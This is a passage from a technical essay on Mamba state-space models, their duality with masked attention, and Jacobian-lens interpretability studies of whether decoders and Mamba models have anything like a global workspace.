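Mamba-3 addresses some of these limits. Its most important change for tracking is that the state can rotate. Mamba-2 multiplies its old state by a factor between 0 and 1, which can shrink the numbers in the state but never reverse their signs. Mamba-3 treats these numbers in pairs, like the coordinates of an arrow, and can turn each arrow by an angle that depends on the input.

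This makes it easy to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Each 1 turns the arrow half a circle, and each 0 leaves it where it is. For the string 1, 0, 1, an arrow that starts pointing right turns to point left, stays there, and then turns back to point right, so the count is even.

Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones, adjusting the scores for guessing. Mamba-3 scored 100 at telling whether a count was odd or even, while Mamba-2 scored 0.9. On arithmetic with brackets, they scored 87.75 and 0.88. Mamba-3 failed both tasks when the researchers removed its rotations. Gated DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, scored 100 and 93.5 on the same tasks, so there is more than one way to improve tracking.

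However, rotations do not solve the five-tray problem, because the order of swaps matters. Turning an arrow by 30 degrees and then 60 gives the same result as turning it by 60 and then 30. Lahoti and colleagues make their claims about tracking mainly for simpler problems.

Two other changes affect how inputs enter the state. Mamba-3 combines the current input with the previous one inside the update, so it doesn't need the separate short convolution. One version also lets each head write several inputs at once without enlarging its state. With half the state size of Mamba-2, this version predicts text about as well.

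None of this combines the separate states. The rotations link pairs of numbers within a head, but the heads still do not exchange content during the update. The gates and angles also still depend on the layer's input.

State-space models also still struggle to look up details. Lahoti and colleagues compared models with 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. On two tasks that required extracting facts from loosely organised documents, the transformer scored 48.9 and 58.4, while the basic version of Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and 23.4. The gap was much smaller on trivia questions, where the transformer scored 67.5 and Mamba-3 scored 64.5. When the models had to find one planted item in a text twice as long as those in training, Mamba-3 succeeded 88.2 per cent of the time, Mamba-2 succeeded 62.0 per cent of the time and the transformer never succeeded. Lahoti and colleagues think the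 transformer's failure may come from how it encodes positions, so it may be weak evidence about attention itself.

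## One computation, two descriptions: state-space layers as masked attention

A state-space layer updates a running state with each token, while an attention layer keeps every token and reads from them. But Dao and Gu proved that a large class of state-space layers, including Mamba-2's, can also be described exactly as a kind of causal attention. This complicates any count of workspaces, because only one of the two descriptions contains a running state.

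### Unrolling the recurrence

In a state-space layer, the third state depends on the second, which depends on the first. Substituting each into the next gives

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

The readout at any token i is therefore a sum over that token and all earlier ones:

y_i = sum over j ≤ i of C_i (A_i … A_(j+1)) B_j x_j

For j = i, the product in brackets is empty and counts as 1. The coefficient of x_j is a weight that determines how much position i takes from position j. These weights form a matrix with zeros above the diagonal, as in causal attention, because no position takes anything from a later one.

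The one-number state with inputs 8, 0 and 4 and gates 1, 0 and 0.5 makes this easy to check. Here A is 1 minus the gate, B is the gate and C is 1. The third token's weight on the first is A_3 A_2 B_1, or 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The full matrix has the rows [1, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0] and [0.5, 0, 0.5]:

| Token | Weight on 8 | Weight on 0 | Weight on 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
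| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 |

The outputs are 8, 8 and 6, the same as the recurrence gives.

In Mamba-2, each head shrinks its whole state by a single factor a_t, so the weight simplifies to

(a_i … a_(j+1)) × (C_i · B_j)

C_i and B_j work like a query and a key, and x_j is the value. The product of the a's acts as a mask that shrinks with the distance between the two positions. If every a is 1, it becomes the ordinary causal mask. The main difference from a decoder is the lack of a softmax, so the weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

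In the original Mamba, each number in the state fades at its own rate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Structured State-Space Duality*, proved that such a layer equals a sum of attention-like matrices, one for each number in the state. According to Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-3 can also be described as either a state-space layer or masked attention, with a more elaborate mask.

### The limit set by the size of the state

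A layer that outputs the first input at token 3 and the second input at token 4 must give those two inputs the weights [1, 0] at token 3 and [0, 1] at token 4. A state of one number is not enough for this, because it would have to hold both inputs after token 2.

Dao and Gu show that, in general, if the state has N places, every block of the matrix on or below the diagonal has a rank of at most N. The rank is the number of rows that are not just combinations of other rows. In the example with 8, 0 and 4, N is 1. The last two tokens' weights on the first two inputs are [1, 0] and [0.5, 0]. The second row is half the first, so this block has a rank of 1. In a Mamba-2 head with 128 places, the rank of such a block cannot exceed 128, however long the text.

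Softmax attention has no such limit. For example, the rows of scores [1, 2] and [2, 4] have a rank of one because the second is twice the first. Softmax turns them into [0.27, 0.73] and [0.12, 0.88], which are not multiples of each other, so the rank becomes two. Hu and colleagues extend this to any length. If the score for positions i and j is i × j, the scores have a rank of one, but after softmax the rank equals the number of tokens. A state-space layer with a fixed state size therefore cannot reproduce softmax attention exactly on texts of every length.

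Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, explain where the extra rank comes from. Softmax raises e to the power of each score s, which equals the infinite sum 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …. Each term corresponds to a recurrent network with its own state. With keys of 64 numbers, the state for s has 64 places, the one for s² has 4,096 and the one for s³ has 262,144. Later terms usually matter less, but an exact match would need all of them. *Understanding the differences in Foundation Models* (2024) also arrives at an infinite state, and notes that an attention layer never forms that state.

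Trained networks may not use all this freedom. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) cites evidence that softmax does not raise the rank of real attention matrices by much.

### A transformer as a recurrent network

A causal decoder can also be described as a recurrent network, which takes a token and an old state and produces an output and a new state. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) does this by counting the decoder's key-value cache as its state. Each new state is the old one plus a key and a value for the latest token, so the state grows with the text. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) also treats the cache as an exact internal state, since the cache and the next token together determine the next cache. Oren and colleagues add that their argument does not depend on caching, so it also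 applies to a decoder that recomputes every key and value at each step.

They also tested how much of this growing state decoders need. Their method limits the cache to a fixed number of entries and, once it is full, drops the entry that receives the least attention from the newest token. On a collection of books, three models with about 7 billion parameters each came within 0.4 points of their normal perplexity with 512 entries instead of 4,096. Answering questions about scientific papers required about half the full cache. A decoder limited in this way has a bottleneck, and its current processing affects what stays in the cache. The experiment suggests that ordinary decoders keep their whole cache but often make little use of most of it.

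### Several ways to run one layer

Dao and Gu warn against confusing a function with an algorithm that computes it. The recurrence and the matrix are two algorithms for one function, and a third combines them. It cuts the text into blocks, uses the matrix within each block, and passes a state from one block to the next. Their sample code uses blocks of 64 tokens. For one Mamba-2 head and a text of 8,192 tokens, the three compare as follows:

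| Method | States computed | Weights between tokens computed |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 8,192, each replacing the last | none |
| Blocks of 64 | 128, one at the end of each block | about 266,000 |
| Whole matrix | none | about 33.6 million |

Apart from rounding, all three give the same outputs. Engineers use blocks for training because modern chips are good at large matrix multiplications. When generating text, a model has to produce each token before it can process the next, so it normally uses the recurrence. A model can use both methods in one conversation, processing the prompt in blocks and then generating its reply token by token.

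A state-space model can generate text token by token without storing a new state each time. *ReplaySSM*, a post on the website of Mamba's co-designer Tri Dao, describes a method that keeps an old state and a short list of recent inputs. Suppose the state is empty, the input is 4, B is (1, 2) and C is (3, 1). The usual method writes 4 × (1, 2) = (4, 8) into the state and reads out 3 × 4 + 1 × 8 = 20. The post's method first multiplies B by C, which gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, then multiplies by the input, which also gives 20, without forming the new state. The layer adds what it reads from the old state, and updates that state only when the list is full. This makes generation up to 1.48 times faster.

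If the number of workspaces depends only on the function a layer computes, it must be the same for all these methods. But if it depends on the causal process that computes the function, a layer might have one lasting store while the model generates text, and either none or a series of them while it processes input.

### If only the function counts

Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated whether one system could be conscious while another with identical inputs and outputs is not. Their arguments also apply to counting workspaces, and applying them this way doesn't require a view on whether machines have experiences.

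The best-known argument for the functional side is the unfolding argument, which Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) set out its premises in *When philosophical nuance matters*. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which rest on people's reports. Any recurrent network can be matched by a feed-forward network, in which information flows only one way, that has the same inputs and outputs. No experiment can tell the two apart without looking inside them, and looking inside does not settle the question, because researchers are still trying to find out which inner workings produce consciousness. The conclusion is that theories which tie consciousness to recurrence are either false or untestable.

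A state-space model also gives the same answers whether engineers run it as a recurrence or as masked attention, so no test of its behaviour could reveal a workspace in one case and not in the other.

Usher and colleagues reply that different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so this argument would also rule out theories on which the algorithm matters. They cite the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary robot, which behaves like a person by looking up every response in an enormous table. Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on its relations to other mental states as well as to inputs and outputs, so they can deny that this robot is intelligent. Global workspace theory also concerns internal processing. A table of all Mamba's answers would have no contents competing to enter a store and nothing to receive a broadcast.

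The functional side has a better answer here than in the original debate because it can apply its standard to each layer instead of the whole model. The different ways of running a state-space model produce the same output from every layer at every position, and differ only in the steps inside each layer. A table of final answers does not provide this layer-by-layer agreement.

### If the causal process counts

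Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that equal outputs are not enough. They compare two machines. The first has two memory cells, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, flipped if the input is 1. The second has a separate pair of components for every step and computes each component only once. If both machines output x, their outputs are identical for as many steps as the second machine has pairs.

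The difference appears when someone intervenes. Holding y at 1 in the first machine requires changing one cell, and that change affects everything that follows. In the second, it requires coordinated changes to a series of components, because no single component corresponds to y over time. Kanai and Ma conclude that the machines differ in internal organisation, but leave open whether that difference matters for consciousness.

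Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another, goes further. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a purely feed-forward system cannot be conscious, whatever it does. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a small example of two networks that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The recurrent one has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the other, a one-way chain, has none.

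Interfering with a state-space layer would also reveal a difference between its token-by-token and whole-matrix runs. In the token-by-token run, overwriting the state after token 500 changes the information available to all later tokens. The whole-matrix run has no state to overwrite, so an experimenter would have to change the contributions of the first 500 tokens to every later output.

Unrolling a recurrent network the size of a human brain is only a thought experiment. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* estimates that it would take "supra-astronomical resources", even for a few hundred milliseconds. Engineers routinely unroll state-space layers, and this also changes the timing, because a parallel run processes early and late tokens together. The original argument leaves timing unchanged. *Time consciousness* points out that an unfolded network turns inputs into outputs differently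 from the recurrent one, but at the same times.

The best objection to the causal view is that it makes the count depend on seemingly irrelevant details. In the *ReplaySSM* method, the length of the list determines how often the layer stores a new state, so an engineer who lengthened the list to save time might change how often this happens without changing any layer's output.

Someone who favours the causal view could accept this, or describe the process in less detail. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes theories that require a system to preserve an algorithm from those that require it to preserve a physical causal structure. Requiring only the same algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because the recurrence and the matrix are different algorithms. The description would have to leave out how a layer computes its output but still be detailed enough to exclude Block's table. A description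 of each layer's output meets both requirements, but at that level the causal view agrees with the functional one about these runs.

### Which tests depend on the description

Joint access is the same under every description. In the example, the third output draws on both 8 and 4, whether the layer keeps a state or multiplies by a matrix.

The bottleneck also remains, because the rank limit is a property of the matrix itself. A parallel run can pass no more information from earlier tokens to later ones than the state could have carried, even though it holds all the inputs in memory and has no small store. The inputs still compete for that limited influence.

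Content-dependent selection and re-entry do not change either, because every run uses the same gates and passes the same results to later layers. It is less clear whether common content changes. A state-space layer passes only the lenient version of that test, which requires a shared store, and only the recurrence provides one. In the whole-matrix run, each position draws directly on the earlier inputs, as in a causal decoder.

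Continuity depends most on the description. The token-by-token run has one store that it keeps updating, the run in blocks updates its store only once every 64 tokens, and the whole-matrix run has none. A looser test would require only that later outputs depend on earlier inputs as if through an updated state. Every run would pass it, but so would an ordinary decoder as Oren and colleagues describe it. Mamba would then differ from a decoder only in having a state of fixed size, which concerns the bottleneck rather than continuity.

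This ambiguity arises because Mamba's gates don't depend on the layer's own state. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* notes that recurrent networks such as the LSTM, whose gates depend on earlier results, have no matrix form of this kind. If a state-space layer's contents determined what entered it next, the layer would pass the test of content-dependent selection by itself, but engineers could no longer skip computing the intermediate states.

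## What the Jacobian lens finds in decoders and in Mamba models

A network's design limits where information can go, but what information it carries depends on training, so researchers have to look inside a trained model to find out whether it has anything like a workspace. Much of the recent evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied to Claude. Wang and Reid have since extended it to the recurrent states of Mamba models, so similar measurements now exist for two of the three designs, causal decoders and state-space models.

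### From a vector to a list of words

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens is a way to look for such unstated words.

It starts from a small change. If one entry of a vector in a middle layer changes slightly, the vectors in the final layer change too, at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. It gives the change in each entry of a final vector for each unit of change in each entry of the earlier one. For every layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues computed

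J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read a vector h from that layer, they then calculated

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final vector into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

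Averaging across texts separates what a direction generally represents from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose a change in some direction raises the score of "eight" by 6 and that of "spider" by 3 in a text about counting legs. In two other texts, the same change raises the score of "spider" by 3 but does not change the score of "eight". The average increases are 2 for "eight" and 3 for "spider", so the lens labels this direction "spider".

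An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the vector, as if every layer encoded information the same way as the final layer. The two methods agree in late layers, but the Jacobian lens finds meaningful words earlier in the network.

Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than entries in a vector, so any vector can be written as a mixture of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors that can be made by mixing a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a vector is the closest mixture of this kind, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting it.

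### A small part of each vector with a large effect

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produced mostly noise in the first third of the layers and showed the next word in the final few. In the middle layers, it often showed concepts that were relevant to the task but that the model was not about to write. About 25 directions were active at a typical position in these layers. Together they never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the vectors, after a correction for what random directions would explain.

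To test whether this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the concept it had chosen for another, such as rugby for soccer. They did this with the lens directions and with concept vectors obtained without the lens, by recording the model's activity after requests to talk about each concept. They split each concept vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and made all the edits the same size. They counted a swap as successful if the new word rose into the model's five most likely answers.

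| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | not applicable | 88 per cent |
| J-space part | 6 to 7 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Remainder | about 93 per cent | 5 per cent |

Swapping the remainder had a small effect, which disappeared when they also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values. The effect must therefore have passed through J-space.

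The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that they control which word the model says. The results on reasoning are more informative. Replacing the concept "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest of the concept did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the J-space coordinates were held fixed.

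Content in a workspace should also serve many processes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to three prompts. But across 16 kinds of question, these swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

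Routine processing can work without J-space. While Claude answered questions about a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Global workspace theory predicts this division between routine and flexible processing.

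### Twenty-five directions, far fewer ideas

In their commentary on the study, Dehaene and Naccache point out that 25 active concepts would far exceed the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. They suspect that many of the 25 are facets of one object or scene, because the lens gives related words separate directions.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by having the model read lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted how many of the list's words ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked that high, however long the list became, and only one or two did in any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list ranked in the top 25 within the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read. The lens was evidently showing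 the category through many of the words that belong to it.

When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens's readout within a few words. A new topic displaced the old one, but more tokens on the same topic did not. This is good evidence of a bottleneck at each position, but weaker evidence of one in the whole network, because later positions can still read every word's entries in the key-value cache.

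The limit also depends on the task. The model could hold two concepts at the same position when told to, but had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate and think it is unclear whether the limit resembles the human one.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that the lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. A model might have one direction for "sheepdog", or separate directions for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it, and the lens would miss them. If the workspace contains many concepts like these, its capacity could be larger than such counts suggest.

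### A sharp choice between two readings

Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of ignition, and proposed showing the model stimuli of graded strength. Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test with words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …", they fed the network a blend of the input vectors for two countries, and varied the blend from entirely one country to entirely the other.

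In the early layers, the vector at that position changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. Near the threshold, it was closer to one country for some sentences and to the other for the rest, as in human ignition.

The sharp switch begins at about the depth where the lens starts to show coherent words, which supports the comparison with ignition. But the switch also appears in the full vectors, where most of the variance lies outside J-space, so it may be a general feature of how middle layers resolve a word's meaning. It does become sharp somewhat earlier in J-space. The experiment also compares two readings of one word at one position, so it does not test whether contents at different positions compete for a place in a common store.

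### One code, many positions

Gurnee and colleagues describe the limited workspace as belonging to each token position, so a long text would have many of them.

The positions clearly share a code. The lens averages over positions, so at a given layer it has one direction for "spider" wherever the concept appears in the text, and the swaps show that the network uses such directions at many positions. This resembles a greenhouse in which every program keeps its own small board but all of them write in the same language. The common language makes messages easy to pass on, but the boards remain separate.

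The network does pass them on. Gurnee and colleagues used attention heads' weights to identify the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that copied J-space directions most strongly and faithfully, then switched those heads off. In the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent of the lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off as many random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

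The loss was much greater in a task that required the model to carry a concept forward. The researchers inserted a concept into the vectors of the user's message and later asked the model what thought it had detected. The model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials with the heads working and 9 per cent without them.

Contents can therefore last from one position to the next, although each position has its own vectors. In the middle layers, the lens's top word also stayed the same across nearby positions more often than expected by chance. Dehaene and Naccache report a preliminary test of longer gaps, modelled on conditioning experiments in which people need conscious access to connect two events separated in time. Claude read sequences in which the first word determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing J-space contents impaired Claude's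 prediction of the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent.

Content carries over between positions without a persistent store. Gurnee and colleagues note that a decoder's workspace doesn't need to maintain its contents, because any later position can use attention to retrieve what an earlier one computed. They expect the contents to change more abruptly from one token to the next than a person's thoughts do. They also acknowledge that the broadcast they found involves no recurrent loop.

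### Doubts about a unified stream

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues doubt that there is a single stream, because even within one position, J-space might be a collection of useful but largely unrelated representations.

Part of their worry is about how the researchers found these directions. The lens selects directions that influence later words, and such directions are likely to have large effects inside the network too, so their wide spread could be a result of this selection. They could still reach other parts of the network by many independent routes.

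The attention heads that copy J-space would be a shared route, which a stream requires. But the published scores average over many directions, so a head could score well by copying one part of J-space accurately and the rest badly. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues would find the evidence more convincing if single heads copied most of J-space accurately.

The mechanism that selects what enters J-space is also unknown. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the same information enters J-space for some tasks but not others. For example, the number of characters in a line appears there when the model has to report it, but not when the model only has to decide where to break the line. In multi-step arithmetic, one result in J-space leads to the next, so present contents influence later ones. It is still unclear whether all the current contents jointly affect what enters next, as a single store would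 require.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reported in another commentary that the core findings also held in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are unlikely to be specific to Claude. Nanda was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but suspected that some of the more detailed claims about its structure have other explanations or do not carry over to other models.

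If a model works out "France" before "Paris", then swapping "France" should take effect in earlier layers than swapping "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern on average, but in Nanda's replication in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. In those cases the model may have combined a general notion of Frenchness with the request for a capital, without taking two separate steps. Nanda gave no strong opinion on whether any of this amounts to a global workspace.

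### A lens for the recurrent state

In a decoder, the obvious place to look for J-space is the residual stream. In a state-space model, one can also look in the recurrent state that each layer keeps. Wang and Reid built a lens for both the residual stream and the recurrent state.

Their state lens uses the same kind of average, but takes the derivative of the final vectors with respect to a layer's state after each token. In Mamba-2, it turns the 655,360 numbers of one layer's state into a vector of 2,560 numbers, which the model's output step can convert into words. It treats the state of all 80 heads in a layer as one long list, so it cannot show whether one head holds a concept or many heads hold parts of it.

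A state can affect the output in two ways: through what the layer reads from it now, and through the later states it turns into. The full version of the lens counts both. Let r be the effect through the current readout and a the share of the state that survives each step. The total effect g then follows from working backwards through the text:

g_t = r_t + a_(t+1) g_(t+1)

In a simple example, the state is one number, r is 2 at each of three tokens, and half of the state survives each step. The effect of the third state is 2, the effect of the second is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and the effect of the first is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Wang and Reid used a simpler version of the lens as a control. It counts only the current readout, so it would give 2 for each state.

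They tested the lenses on prompts with a known unspoken intermediate. For each one they took the concept's best rank in any layer and converted the ranks into a score. A lens that always ranked the right concept first would score 1, one that always ranked it tenth about 0.5, and one that never placed it in the top 100 would score 0. To combine the two readouts, they scaled each to the same length and added them. These are the results for Mamba-2:

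| Task | Residual stream | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Tasks across languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Planning a rhyme | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Correcting a typing error | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state did better than the residual stream on every task, and the combination did best on all but one. When Wang and Reid shuffled the state's numbers before combining the readouts, the score on multi-step questions fell to 0.431, below that of the residual stream alone, so the improvement does not come merely from having more numbers to read. In Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3, a simple sum of the two readouts also beat the residual stream on at least five of the six tasks.

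Mamba-2's residual stream was about as readable on these questions as that of Pythia, a transformer of similar size, which scored 0.470. The state therefore seems to add something to the residual stream rather than make up for an unusually empty one. These scores measure whether a lens can find a concept, but a network may never use a concept it holds.

### Seattle, May and a list of words

The Space Needle prompt, which asks what lies north of the U.S. state where the tower stands, shows how readouts from Mamba-2's recurrent state and residual stream can differ over time. Wang and Reid tracked "Seattle", which the prompt never names. In one of the model's middle layers, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" was also readable at "Needle", but it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer over the words "its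 northern border", then returned to first place at the last token, where the model had to answer.

Another prompt, about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, did not fit the idea that the state stores a concept until the residual stream uses it. "May" became prominent in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state's top 100, and the model still gave the month's number correctly. Wang and Reid chose both examples by hand, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

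Their more systematic test used lists of 80 words. At each comma, the researchers counted how many earlier words ranked among the top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the states of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 held an average of 7.5, 6.7 and 5.9 words, respectively, compared with 2.1 in Pythia's residual stream.

These results suggest that earlier words are easier to find in Mamba's state than in its residual stream. The residual streams of the three Mamba models, measured in the same way, held only about 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0 words. The results do not mean that Mamba remembers more than a transformer, because Pythia keeps its record of earlier words in the key-value cache, which the lens did not read.

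The count also depends on the number of layers examined. For Mamba-1, it was 0.3 words with only some of the layers and 7.5 with 63 layers. Different layers can show different words, so the total may come from many partial stores rather than one store with room for seven words.

### Putting concepts in and changing them

A memory becomes more like a workspace if the model can report and use what it contains. Wang and Reid inserted a concept into the state while the model read a question about whether it had detected an injected thought. They then supplied the start of an answer saying that it had detected one, and checked whether the next word named the concept. The basic version of Mamba-3 named it in 49 of 101 trials, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 in none of 99. The same test on Mamba-3's residual stream succeeded 6 times.

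Mamba-3's state can evidently supply content that the model can report. But the injection was eight times the usual size of the activity, and the supplied answer already included the claim that there was a thought. The test does not show that the model would notice an injected concept unprompted, or report what its state normally contains.

They next tried to change the model's reasoning. Earlier methods add the new concept's direction b and subtract the old one's, a, in proportion to how strongly a is present. If that measure happens to be negative, the edit pushes the wrong way. Wang and Reid used its absolute size:

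new x = x + |x · a| (b − a)

With this method, editing only Mamba-3's state produced the answer that fitted the new concept on 16 of 90 questions, though the unedited model already gave that answer on one of them. Editing both the state and the residual stream never produced the fitting answer. For example, when "elephant" was changed to "snake" and the fitting answer was "tongue", editing the state alone produced "tongue", but editing both produced "snake".

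The two places may not interfere with each other, because editing the residual stream alone also gave no fitting answers. In 63 of the 90 cases, the model said the new concept instead, and with both edits it did so in 74. The residual edit may have been so strong that it made the model say the word before it could reason with it. With an older method that kept the sign, editing the state alone gave 12 fitting answers and editing both gave 14, so whether the edits conflict depends on the method. Wang and Reid leave the mechanism open.

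In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, the new method had almost no effect on reasoning when applied to the state alone. Mamba-2 shows most clearly that what a lens can read may not be what the model uses. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions at a time from its state, throughout the middle half of the network, all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct.

### No ignition in the state

Wang and Reid also repeated the experiment with blends of two countries. They measured the width of the transition, which is the fraction of the range between the two countries over which the response goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its full change. A sharp switch gives a small width, while a response proportional to the blend gives a width of 0.8.

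| Model | Residual stream | State |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41 | none |
| Mamba-1 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Mamba-3 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The figure for Qwen 3.6 27B, from an earlier study by Wang and Reid, was 0.10. The residual streams of the first two Mamba models switched more sharply than Pythia's, so a state-space model can switch fairly abruptly. Their states did not switch as sharply, which fits the way a state changes, since each update blends new content with old and has no step in which one content shuts out another. Mamba-3 showed no sharp switch in its residual stream or its state, although its state responded best to the other tests.

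The Mamba models also failed a test of deliberate control that Claude passed. Telling Claude to think about a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence brought the concept into J-space. In Mamba-1's state, the concept appeared in the lens's top five at a rate of 0.15 whether or not the model was told to focus on it. Pythia showed no benefit from the instruction either, so the failure may be due more to small model size than to recurrent states.

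### Part of the workspace, or a memory beside it

Wang and Reid describe the state as also carrying workspace content. On their reading, a Mamba model has one workspace spread over the residual stream and the state, so a researcher who looks only at the residual stream sees only part of it. The better scores for the combined readout support this reading, as do the edits to the state alone, which brought the chosen word into the top five answers to simple category questions in 258 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 and 662 of 728 on Mamba-3.

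On the other reading, the state is a memory and the residual stream is where contents become available. The state keeps earlier words, lets contents blend and can retain "Seattle" while the residual stream carries something else. On this view, the state matters only through what each layer reads from it, much as a person's memory of breakfast influences their thinking only once it comes to mind.

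Successful edits to the state fit both readings, because changing a memory also changes what the model later recalls. To separate them, researchers could edit the state while holding the residual stream's J-space coordinates fixed, as Gurnee and colleagues held them fixed when swapping the remainder. If the edit still changed the answer, the state would influence the answer independently of the residual stream's J-space. Wang and Reid note that questions about such routes need a separate causal test.

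They did examine whether the two lenses have directions in common. For each layer, they took the 16 directions in the final vector where the lenses overlapped most. Keeping only these directions reduced Mamba-2's combined score on multi-step questions from 0.679 to 0.233, while removing them reduced it only to 0.643. Most of the readable content therefore lies outside the strongest overlap. This counts slightly against a single common format, but the remaining directions may also contain shared information.

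Interpreting the state as memory fits the design better, because the residual stream and the state each have only some of the properties of a workspace. The residual stream makes contents available to many parts of the network but starts afresh at every token. The state lasts, but only its own layer can read it. The case for calling the state a workspace is especially weak in Mamba-2, whose state appears full of readable concepts that the model can do without. The case is strongest in Mamba-3, where editing the state alone can redirect reasoning.

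The comparison with decoders is much less certain. Wang and Reid's models differ in size, training data and vocabulary as well as design. The pure Mamba models have between 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, and before any editing they answered only 20, 25 and 27 of the 90 reasoning questions correctly, while Pythia answered 19. Models that can rarely take two reasoning steps internally offer little chance to observe a workspace. The lens also scores only words that form a single token. Larger Mamba models, trained on the same data as a matching transformer, would be a much better test.

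### What an encoder version would need

There appears to be no comparable study of an encoder such as BERT or ModernBERT, and the lens would need to be adapted for one. It averages the effects of a change at one position over that position and later ones, because in a causal decoder the change cannot affect earlier positions. In an encoder, a change at any position can affect every other position, so the average would have to include earlier positions too.

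This would change the balance of the average as well as its range. In a decoder reading 128 tokens, a change at the first position can affect all 128 final vectors, while a change at the last can affect only its own. The decoder therefore has 8,256 pairs of changed and affected positions. In an encoder, a change at any position can affect all 128 vectors, which makes 16,384 pairs.

The meaning of "now or later" would also have to change. Nanda attributes most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens to its use of later tokens. After the name "Michael Jordan", for instance, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up soon. An encoder learns to fill in missing words rather than write the next one, so the natural equivalent would measure how a vector affects the words the encoder would put into blanks elsewhere in the text. Researchers would have to include such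 blanks in the texts they use to compute the average. A version based on a classifier's output would find categories instead of words.

Some of the experiments would transfer easily to encoders. An encoder can fill the blank in "The animal that spins webs has … legs", so researchers could swap "spider" for "ant" in its internal representation and see whether the number changes. Asking an encoder to think of a sport or report an injected thought would make little sense, because encoders do not normally follow instructions.

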